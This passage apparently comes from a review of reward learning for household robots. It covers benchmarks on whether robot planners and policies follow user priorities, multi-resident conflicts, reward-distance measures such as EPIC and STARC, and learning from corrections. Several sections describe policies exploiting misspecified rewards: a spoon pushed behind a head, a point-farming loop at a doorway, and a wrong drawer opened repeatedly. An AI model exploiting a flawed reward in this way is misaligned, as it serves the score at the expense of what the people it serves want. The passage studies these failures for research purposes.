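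Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models examples of bad behaviour along with its instructions. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of the failed attempts improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller in a kitchen where nobody has recorded the robot's failures.

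One objection is that the missing information is physical, since a camera cannot measure how hard a hand is gripping. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same attempts well without touching anything. This is a good answer for spilled nuts, but their test used human judgement as the standard, so it could not reveal faults that the evaluators also missed. Another objection is that a reward model could output an uncertainty estimate instead. Tian and colleagues answer that engineers need examples of bad behaviour to measure how often a model wrongly rates it as good. They are more open to written rules that software can check, but doubt that such rules can yet cover everything that happens in an ordinary room.

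The drawer experiments support their argument but also narrow it. RoboReward and Robometer were both trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, and Robometer was also trained on many real failures, yet neither could reliably identify which drawer an instruction meant. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. By the same reasoning, a model meant to account for the risk to laptops would need pairs of successful deliveries, one over the keyboard and one around it, each judged by a person.

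### Catching a success that nobody wanted

Like the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, *SafeStage* (2026) found faults in many successful attempts. About 71% broke a safety requirement before, during or after the task. A monitor that watches for failure may miss these faults. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in 100 real attempts by looking for progress that stalled or reversed. It beat the four alternatives they tried, with an average score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.58 for folding a towel. This method could miss the danger when a robot moves a mug smoothly over a laptop, because the task is still making steady progress. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suggest training a separate output on safety labels, which Robometer does not yet have.

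Other monitors use the policy's own internal signals. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, warns that these signals measure whether behaviour looks reliable or familiar to the policy, not whether the task succeeded. This is a particular weakness after training on a flawed reward, because a policy that opened the wrong drawer thousands of times during training may do it again without showing any uncertainty.

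## Do today's household robot models follow a user's priorities when told them?

A robot model with no written reward function can still show consistent priorities in its choices, and an observer can compare these with the user's. A simpler approach is for the user to tell the robot what matters to them. In tests published in 2026, however, the models often failed to follow the priorities they were told.

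### Default priorities

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use as planners. Such a planner chooses the robot's next action based on a camera image, and other software handles the movements. The models were small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could comfort the woman or mop the floor so that nobody slips, and neither choice is simply correct.

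Language models wrote the scenes, using details of real people from 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. For each scene they proposed 17 actions, each intended to serve a different value. To label an action, a language model wrote a first-person account of how each affected person might react to it, then extracted the value the action prioritized. The software sorted these values into ten household norms, such as safety, privacy, efficiency and "accommodation", which means fitting in with what people are doing. An image generator then drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint. After automatic filters and about 30 hours of checking images by hand, 8,707 of the 16,000 scenes remained, with an average of about seven actions each.

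Each model chose the action it considered most appropriate, five times per scene, with the actions in a different order each time. Han and colleagues counted every choice as a win for the chosen action's norm over the norms of the rejected actions. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each norm i a positive number wᵢ:

P(norm i wins against norm j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If w were 3 for safety and 1 for privacy, safety would win three times out of four. With w = exp(β × reward), the formula is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options. The logarithm of w therefore works like an inferred reward for each norm, although nobody wrote those rewards.

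Safety and accommodation scored high across the models, while privacy and security (safeguarding sensitive information) scored low in many of them. The benchmark has no correct default answer, so a low score is not in itself an error. The scores also depend on what was at stake in the scenes. For example, a wet floor may have been more urgent than a private letter open on a desk. But if a robot gives privacy low priority by default, a user who cares a great deal about it would have to say so, and the robot would have to act on that.

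### Asking for a different priority

Han and colleagues next told the models which norm to put first. The model's default action already served that norm in some cases but not others.

| Requested norm | Correct choices, lowest to highest model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the default | 65.3–79.7% | about 35% |
| Different from the default | 13.4–24.6% | about 20% |

The results in the second row fit a model that sometimes obeys the request but more often returns to its default action or picks a third one. They look like guessing but probably aren't, because a model that ignored the request would mostly repeat its default action, which is always wrong in that row, and would score close to zero. The reason makes little difference to the user, since the robot still does the wrong thing four times out of five.

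The models usually failed to follow conflicting requests even when they could tell which action served which norm. Han and colleagues asked them separately to match actions to norms, and where a model did so correctly, it still followed the conflicting request only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. All ten models did better on conflicting requests when the researchers replaced the broad norm with a more specific value from the scene, such as protecting an item labelled for someone's allergy, but the best still reached only 31.2%.

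Training helped far more. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on 70% of the scenes, showing it the right action for each requested norm. On unseen scenes, its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18.0% to 77.8%, so small models can learn to override their defaults. However, the test scenes came from the same generator and labelling process as the training scenes, so part of the gain may come from learning how the labels work. On separate questions, where the model had to pick the written response that fitted a requested value, accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

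Language models supplied the residents' reactions in the benchmark, and real residents might object to different things. The planners chose from a written list using one image and some background text, and no robot carried out their choices. Han and colleagues left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They did not run Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, on every image because that would have been too expensive and slow. Larger models may follow these requests much better, so the near-chance results are weak evidence about a robot that uses one.

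### Finishing the task and ignoring the preference

A planner that picks the right action still needs a policy that carries it out the way the user wants. In *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues gave six vision-language-action models a task and a preference in the same prompt, and had them control a simulated arm. Of the 37 preferences, eight concerned movement, such as speeding up or keeping away from the stove, and 14 concerned handling, such as picking up a mug by its handle. The other 15 described the user, for example as someone who prefers red objects, which affected which object the robot should choose.

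The satisfaction score takes three steps:

1. Software measures how well a run fits the preference. For movement, it uses quantities such as the distance between the robot's path and the stove. For handling, it checks key points in the run and has a vision-language model inspect images. For user descriptions, it records which objects the robot handled.
2. The run gets a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. Li and colleagues set the cut-offs using statistics from recorded trajectories and human inspection.
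3. The label counts only if the robot completed the task. The final score is the average over all runs, with zero for every failure.

Suppose a robot carries a mug past a stove four times. It completes three runs, which are labeled 1, 1/4 and 1/4. In the fourth, it keeps well clear of the stove but drops the mug, so that run counts as 0. Its task success is 75%, and its satisfaction score is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 37.5%.

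These are the results for movement preferences, before any training on preferences:

| Model | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 90.0% | 20.7% |
| UniVLA | 90.0% | 10.2% |
| π0-fast | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 16.7% | 4.2% |

π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, may have scored 24.4% on satisfaction without clearly doing what the user asked in any run. That score is a quarter of its 97.5% success rate, which is what it would get if every completed run earned the lowest label above zero. The handling preferences show the same pattern, with 100% success and 25% satisfaction. If so, the partial credit may reflect how the robot would have moved anyway. With user descriptions, success and satisfaction were both 19.1%, because a robot that picks the wrong object also fails the task.

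Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RoboFollow* why a capable robot might respond so little to words. In many training scenes only one task makes sense, so a policy can learn to do it from the picture alone. They measured the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known, called entropy. In LIBERO, the older task set on which Li and colleagues built their benchmark, it is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. Guo and colleagues built scenes with 3.78 bits, or about 14 equally likely tasks, and fine-tuned nine policies on them.

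One group of instructions specified how to move, including points to pass through and the final orientation of an object. On familiar scenes and instructions, π0.5 completed 81.3% of these tasks. When objects swapped places, it completed 53.8%. When the objects stayed put but the instruction combined familiar requirements in a new way, it completed none, and no other policy completed more than 2%. π0.5 still earned 30% of the credit for aiming at the right objects and points, so some of these failures were partial. But a robot that has learned separately to go around a vase and to set a mug down with its handle to the left may not manage both when a user asks for them together.

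### What preference training achieves

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that satisfied the stated preferences. Across all three kinds of preference, the fine-tuned model's satisfaction score was 82.5% in the training layouts and 28.4% in new ones. Task success also fell, from 85.0% to 37.5%. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average label of a completed run, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.76. In new layouts, the robot usually failed to finish the task, but when it did finish, it still mostly satisfied the preference.

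People often imply a preference without stating it. In one test, the prompt described a mug as just out of the microwave and too hot to touch, which implied that the robot should use the handle. The fine-tuned model scored 42.6% on such prompts. Adding ordinary demonstrations without preferences to the training mixture raised that score to 70.1%, but lowered the model's score on explicit movement preferences from 85.4% to 66.1%. For a fixed number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts worked better than collecting more in each layout.

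When the prompt contained two conflicting preferences, satisfaction fell from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the scoring counted only the one the robot satisfied better. The robot did not consistently favor either one. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of runs, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. A user might accept either of the first two results, but the third is useless. The benchmark did not test whether a robot could notice the conflict and ask about it.

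### Systems that personalise a robot

Fine-tuning can also remove a robot's ability to follow preferences. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated arm that had learned to obey phrases such as "grasp low". On new tasks, it followed the requested placement 80% of the time and the requested grasp height 88% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of those tasks that showed both styles without labeling them. The arm became better at grasping, but its preference following fell to 52% and 50%, about what it would get by choosing randomly between the two options for each preference.

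Their solution is to train the same network to identify which preference a demonstration shows. A frozen copy of the network then labels the new demonstrations, and the robot learns from the labelled versions. The labels were right 96.4% of the time on average, and preference following stayed at 83% and 90%. The two tasks on a real arm were pushing a bowl around an obstacle, either close to it or well clear of it, and playing a billiards shot, either direct or off the cushion. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs a fixed list of preferences, and the new demonstrations must include every behaviour a user might request.

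Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare pairs of attempts on each quality separately. An overall comparison doesn't show whether people preferred an attempt for its speed or its carefulness. A reward model learns a score for each quality, and the policy trains on those scores. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method performed 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall comparisons.

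Newer general models may also narrow the gap. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7, a later model than π0.5, on prompts that include how to do a task as well as what to do (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Guo and colleagues note that its developers report stronger instruction following, but neither Guo's team nor Li's tested the model.

A household robot needs to know some things about particular belongings, such as which mug is whose. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares the user's view through smart glasses and asks about objects as the user handles them. In a study with 18 people in a simulated home, 11 ranked it first, ahead of a robot that saved its questions until after the chore and one that left the teaching to them. Overall workload did not differ significantly among the three, and some people found the questions disruptive. The study measured the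 effort of teaching, so it is not evidence that the robot would later bring the right mug more often.

### Whose priorities count in a shared home?

All these systems treat "the user" as one person. Yet 37% of the household images used by Han and colleagues show two or more people, and the reactions behind the labels come from everyone the action affects, including visitors. The labels record which value an action serves, but not whose wishes should prevail. Two of the ten norms are to follow the owner's commands and to maximise the owner's interests, which assumes that the robot knows who the owner is and that the owner comes first. A robot that gives privacy a low priority may suit its buyer but be unpleasant for a lodger or a teenager.

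An engineer could add up the residents' rewards. In the first kitchen, suppose the laptop's owner has a spill penalty of 1 per percentage point, while the person waiting for coffee has a penalty of 0.1 and prefers the direct route. If they count equally, the combined penalty is 0.55, which is above the switching point of 0.25, so the robot goes around the laptop. It takes the direct route only if the coffee drinker has more than five sixths of the total weight. Someone therefore has to set the weights on people as well as on features.

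Adding people's rewards together also gives them a reason to exaggerate. With 90% of the weight on the coffee drinker, the combined penalty is 0.19 and the robot carries the coffee past the laptop. If the laptop's owner claims a penalty of 2 instead of 1, the combined penalty becomes 0.29 and the robot takes the detour. Even if both people answer honestly, adding their rewards means treating ten seconds of waiting as equally important to each of them, and nobody has measured whether it is.

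Ranking users by authority avoids having to weigh their preferences numerically. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how language models handle conflicting instructions for written work from 2 to 10 users, with a fixed rule that favours the user with more authority. A household could adopt such a rule for parents and children, but it would not help two adults with equal standing, and a parent could always override a child's request for privacy. *μ-Bench* (2026) uses a more flexible idea of authority to test voice assistants. In one scenario, a parent has to reach the airport before 10:00 and a child asks to stop at a park on the way. The assistant has to reconcile the two requests while respecting what each person is entitled to decide.

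Another possibility is to let one resident decide how the robot treats the others. The home robot in *COMMET* (2025) uses a language model to predict, from earlier cases, how its user would want a conflict resolved, such as when another person tries to give it orders in the middle of a task. This could work well when a visitor interrupts the robot's washing-up, but it also lets the main user decide how much influence the other residents have.

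Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose weighing people's reasons. Their case study involves a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things from an assistive robot. Each possible decision and each reason has a base score between 0 and 1, and reasons can support or attack a decision. If E is the total strength of the supporting reasons minus that of the attacking ones, the final strength of a decision is

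base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is positive, and

base − base × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise.

In the mug example, both routes can start with a base score of 0.5. The open laptop supports the detour and counts against the direct route, with a strength of 0.8. The coffee drinker's meeting, which starts in a minute, supports the direct route and counts against the detour, with a strength of 0.4. The detour scores 0.57 and the direct route 0.43, so the robot takes the detour. If it then sees that the laptop is closed, and the strength of that reason drops to 0.1, the detour scores 0.46 and the direct route 0.54, so the robot goes straight.

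The residents can inspect the reasons behind a decision and dispute them, which is harder with a single combined weight. The robot can also respond to a change in the room without retraining. But Civit and colleagues varied the base scores and found that they still determine the outcome, and somebody has to choose those scores too.

Evidence from real families is scarce. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), four members of one family gave a home assistant conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted noisy play, another family member wanted to celebrate, a third needed quiet, and an older relative wanted the lights, television and music off. The developers report that their assistant dealt with the conflict in less than a minute and that an alternative built from several AI agents left the family dissatisfied. A test with one family on one night cannot show whether either result would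 hold in other homes.

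## How can the gap between two reward functions be measured?

The obvious way to compare two reward functions is to compare their weights, but the mug robot shows how misleading this can be. The two kitchens differ only in the way around the laptop, which takes 30 seconds in the first and 40 in the second. The user's spill penalty is 1. Suppose three robots share the user's other penalties and differ only on spills:

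| Robot's spill penalty | Difference from the user's | Regret, first kitchen | Regret, second kitchen | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot whose penalty differs most from the user's does the least harm. Comparing ratios instead of differences changes the order, because 3 is three times the user's penalty of 1, while 0.2 is a fifth of it. But neither comparison accounts for the kitchens, even though which errors matter depends on the kitchen.

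Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed how researchers in human-robot interaction evaluate robots that learn rewards. Many of them simulate users whose weights they know, and report the "alignment" between the learned weights and the true ones. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, and it equals 1 when they point the same way:

alignment = (w_robot · w_user) / (length of w_robot × length of w_user)

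The three mug robots have alignments of 0.946, 0.959 and 0.873, so the robot with a penalty of 3 looks worst. If the engineer writes the user's penalty as 100 per certain spill instead of 1 per percentage point of risk, and converts the robots' penalties too, the alignments become 0.996, 0.999 and 0.9999. The same robot now looks best, although no robot has changed its behaviour.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a vehicle whose user gives equal weight, 0.5 each, to a short path and a smooth one. Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98. In one scene the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52, but when the goal moves, the first has 0.17 and the second 0. Regret in a single scene therefore also fails as a measure, because the scene determines which estimate looks better.

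They also prove that the lost reward has no upper limit for any alignment below 1. This result requires tasks with arbitrarily large feature totals, which a kitchen may not have. Spill risk cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so a robot with a spill penalty of 0.9 can lose its user at most 10 points in one delivery.

In experiments on navigation, driving and serving drinks, the average correlation between alignment and the reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between reward in a training scene and reward in a test scene was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. The experiments used random weights in place of learned ones, so the figures for a good learning method could be quite different.

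### Different numbers, same behaviour

Like multiplying every weight by the same positive number, potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Engineers use it to give a robot early hints while it learns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, credit the result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The new reward for each step is

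new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The potential Φ gives every state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ = 1 and Φ is 0 at the kitchen counter, 3 at the doorway and 5 at the desk, the robot gains 3 on reaching the doorway and 2 more at the desk, and loses 3 if it goes back from the doorway to the counter. Every trip from counter to desk therefore earns 5 extra points. For the robot at 0.2, the direct route's total rises from −3 to 2 and the detour's from −3.2 to 1.8, so the direct route still leads by 0.2. If the engineer forgets the deduction for going back, the robot can repeatedly earn 3 points by stepping in and out of the doorway.

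*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) includes a third change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The direct route has a 5% spill risk, so a penalty of 5 for taking it and a penalty of 100 for a spill both average 5. The two rewards lead to the same choices in this kitchen, but they could lead to different choices if the user buys a steadier mug that cuts the risk to 1%. The spill penalty would then average only 1, while the penalty for taking the route would still be 5.

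In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by these three changes. A good measure should therefore give such pairs a distance of zero.

### Comparing rewards without training a robot

Regret is the measure closest to what the user cares about, but calculating it requires the user's true reward and the robot's finished policy. For the mug robot, the calculation takes a few sums. An engineer has to train a robot that learns by trial and error before calculating its regret, and high regret may come from failed training rather than a bad reward. Low regret can also mislead, as it did in the first kitchen.

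Gleave and colleagues propose an alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares two reward functions directly. It first puts each one into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(x, a, x′) = R(x, a, x′) + average of [γR(x′, A, X′) − R(x, A, X′) − γR(X, A, X′)]

Here x is the current state, a the action and x′ the next state. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. If shaping adds something to the reward of a step, it changes the average by the opposite amount, so the two cancel. EPIC then takes a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards:

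EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The second step is easy to try on the mug robot if we correlate scores for whole routes instead of single steps. Over the three options in the first kitchen, the reward functions of the robots at 0.2, 0.3 and 3 are at distances of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.41 from the user's, which is the same order as their total regret. But these distances depend on which options the engineer includes. Without the option of asking the user, they are 1, 0 and 0. The robot at 3 then looks perfect, although it stops to ask unnecessarily in the second kitchen.

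Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show the same weakness. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when steps were sampled from an expert's movements, but 0.397 when they were sampled from a mixture of expert and random movement. A robot trained on Mirage did much worse than one trained on the true reward, with an average return of −30.4 compared with −5.2.

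EPIC predicted behaviour well for ordinary learned rewards. Two rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, measured on random movement, produced nearly expert behaviour, while two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor behaviour. The same was true in a second maze with the wall moved. A rough EPIC calculation on a simpler task took 17 seconds.

The method also comes with a limit on regret:

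regret ≤ 16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

K is at least 1, and it grows if the trained robots make some movements much more often than those movements appear in the sample. The limit on the loss is loose. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, a distance of 0.1 puts the limit at no less than 1.6 times the typical reward on every step.

EPIC's random combinations of states include steps that no robot could take, such as jumping from the sink to the sofa. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on steps so unlike those in its training data. Its measure, DARD, relies on more realistic steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that both measures become inaccurate when the sample contains few of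 the possible steps. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but a robot that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400. The paper proposes a version of the standard form that is less affected by missing steps.

### A distance that limits regret in both directions

Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, is a family of distances that remove all three harmless changes. One version replaces the reward of each step with the average of

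R(x, a, X′) − V(x) + γV(X′),

where V is the total reward that a fixed reference policy, such as moving at random, would go on to collect. The result measures how much better or worse the action is than what the reference policy does on average. The method then divides each reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

Skalse and colleagues prove two things about this distance. Suppose the robot's reward ranks one policy at least as high as another. Then the user's loss from the robot's switching to it satisfies

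loss ≤ U × (user's best possible reward − worst possible reward) × distance.

They also prove that for some pair of policies the loss is at least L times the same product, where L is positive. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means a large loss is possible. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 can't be converted directly into seconds of waiting or cups of spilled coffee.

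EPIC has neither property when the loss is measured against the range between the user's best and worst policies. Its limit depends on the size of the rewards for individual steps, which may be large even when all the available policies are nearly as good as each other. EPIC would also give a positive distance between the penalty for taking the direct route and the penalty for spilling. That distance is misleading for a robot that stays in one kitchen, but useful for one that may be handed a steadier mug. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to work without knowing how the world responds to actions, and they note that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For example, even opposite rewards lead to no loss in an environment where actions have no effect.

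In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between measured distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Distance is harder to measure in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples, and their estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.9, when the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the shaped copy closest and the opposite reward furthest, at 1.7.

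Skalse and colleagues say STARC takes little computation because V comes from a fixed policy that doesn't have to be improved. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating V can take about as much computation as some methods of finding the best policy, the work that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

### Comparing rankings when nobody knows the true reward

All these measures need the user's reward function, which an engineer has for a simulated user but not for a real one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead ask a person to rank some trajectories and check how well the reward function reproduces the ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

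(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In both kitchens, the user likes the detour best, asking second and the direct route least. The three robots score as follows:

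| Robot's spill penalty | Coefficient, first kitchen | Coefficient, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The robots at 0.3 and 3 both had zero regret in the first kitchen, but their coefficients differed because the robot at 0.3 wrongly ranked the direct route above asking. That mistake was an early sign of trouble in the second kitchen.

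People can rank gambles as well as single outcomes. In an example about driving, a safe trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options therefore disagree on one pair out of six, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

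The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so reversing two routes that the user barely distinguishes lowers it as much as preferring a wet keyboard to a short wait. It is guaranteed to be unaffected by potential shaping only if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. If the person's ranking does not reflect what they want, the coefficient is also wrong.

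The ranking can be short. In a small game about finding food and water, scores from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience then chose between pairs of reward functions for the game. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time when they could see it. The study did not count the time needed to produce the ranking.

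Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. Spacecraft trained on the weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, so the researchers trained reward models to raise the coefficient automatically.

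### Why a reward can pass its test and still fail

A reward model that predicts people's choices accurately on a test set can still train a bad robot. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences and then trained simulated robots on the results:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
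|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, when it should have rewarded a shorter distance between them. These two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head. The resulting policy scored 277 points on the learned reward, while a properly trained policy scored only 124, so the policy training had worked and the error was in the reward.

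Suppose a reward model for the mug delivery scores the detour and asking correctly, but gives the direct route 3 points instead of −7. If the direct route makes up one in a thousand test deliveries, the average error is 0.01. A robot trained on this model will take the direct route every time, for a regret of 3. If the route appears once in a million test deliveries, the average error falls to 0.00001, but the regret is still 3.

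Better coverage solves the problem in this simple case. If each route makes up at least a share p of the test deliveries, regret cannot exceed the average error divided by p. With p at a quarter and an average error of 0.01, regret is at most 0.04. But a real robot can move in so many ways that most of them will be rare or missing in any test set. Training also pushes the robot toward whatever behavior the model overrates, as happened with the robots that opened the wrong drawer.

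Work on language models gives another reason not to rely on accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are two reward models with those levels where training with the more accurate one improves the true reward much more slowly. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything the untrained system produces, so training has only tiny differences in score to learn from. In experiments reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark was negatively correlated with how well a reward model trained other models.

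### Testing a robot with a few questions

A user may not need to know how large the gap is if they can confirm that it is small enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest set of questions that can determine whether a robot's regret is at most some limit ε from every starting state. For example, a tester can ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. Each correct answer rules out some of the reward weights the robot could have.

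In the first kitchen, a robot that prefers the detour to the direct route has a spill penalty above 0.25, and one that prefers the detour to asking has a penalty below 3.5. Checking these two preferences is enough for that kitchen if the robot's other penalties match the user's. In the second kitchen, a robot with both preferences has a penalty between 0.5 and 2.5. That range lies inside the first one, so a robot that passes in the second kitchen will behave well in both. The robots with penalties of 0.2 and 0.3 fail there because they prefer the direct route to the detour, and the robot with a penalty of 3 fails because it prefers asking.

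Brown and colleagues likewise needed only two questions for a simulated island, where a robot has to reach a target without entering the water. In a driving simulator, they asked a simulated person for 100 preferences and built a test from the answers. One six-question test correctly classified every reward as acceptable or unacceptable. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

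Two specially built environments are provably enough to check a robot in every environment with the same states and the same user reward. This requires a tester who can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

The method assumes that the robot always maximises some reward and, for most kinds of question, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the robot and user share. If the robot has no feature for cats, questions about laptops will not reveal that. Watching the robot act in a few situations can never give certainty, because a robot that sometimes acts at random might do the right thing during the test. Answers to questions are also weak evidence about a model with no explicit reward, because they may not match its choices, as Han and colleagues found with household planners.

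### Choosing a measure

An engineer who knows both reward functions, as in a test with simulated users, can calculate regret in many kitchens. Regret is the best choice when planning is quick, because it is in units the user understands. If each policy takes days to train, STARC is a better screening tool for a known environment. EPIC suits a robot that will work in unfamiliar homes, provided the sample includes clumsy and unlikely movements as well as good ones.

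An engineer who can only question the user should start with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which can compare several candidate rewards against one set of rankings, and then use verification questions as a final check. Having the user rank the bad options too helps. In the second kitchen, if the engineer knows only that the user likes the detour best, the spill penalty could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. If the user adds that they would rather be asked than have the coffee go past the laptop, the range narrows to 0.9 to 2.5.

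## How does a robot learn from a correction, and notice when the correction does not fit?

Someone who sees a full mug heading for their laptop will probably push the robot's arm away rather than stop to rank trajectories. Engineers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, and the user has to keep pushing until the mug is past the laptop. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people often push a robot because its objective is wrong. Their robot uses each push as evidence about its reward weights and updates them during the errand.

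### How one push changes the weights

A push moves the arm at one moment, but the feature totals depend on the whole trajectory. The software therefore works in three steps:

1. It spreads the push smoothly along the planned trajectory, to estimate the trajectory the user wants.
2. It compares the feature totals of the two trajectories and changes the weights: new weights = old weights + α × (corrected features − planned features).
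3. It plans the rest of the errand with the new weights and waits for another push.

The rule in step 2 comes from the noisily rational model, plus the assumptions that people prefer to push as little as possible and that the true weights follow a bell curve centred on the robot's starting weights. The rule then gives approximately the most probable weights. The step size α is the variance of the bell curve, so a large α suits a robot whose starting weights may be badly wrong.

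In the first kitchen, the mug robot has a weight of −1 for every ten seconds and −0.2 for every percentage point of spill risk. The user pushes the arm from route A, past the laptop, to route B, around it. This adds ten seconds and removes four percentage points, so the features change by +1 and −4. With α = 0.1, the new weights are

time: −1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.9, and spills: −0.2 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.6.

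Route A now scores −4.8 and route B −3.3, so the robot goes around the laptop. In the second kitchen, where the detour takes 40 seconds, route B scores −4.2, and the robot takes it there too. One push has corrected the robot's choice of route in both kitchens, although its reward function still gives spills less weight, relative to time, than the user does.

Each such push raises route B's reward relative to route A's by α × (1² + 4²) = 17α, where α is the step size. The robot initially preferred route A by 0.2, so a single push changes its route only if α is above about 0.012. With α = 1, one push would change the time weight to 0 and the spill weight to −4.2, and the robot would ask the user to move the laptop every time.

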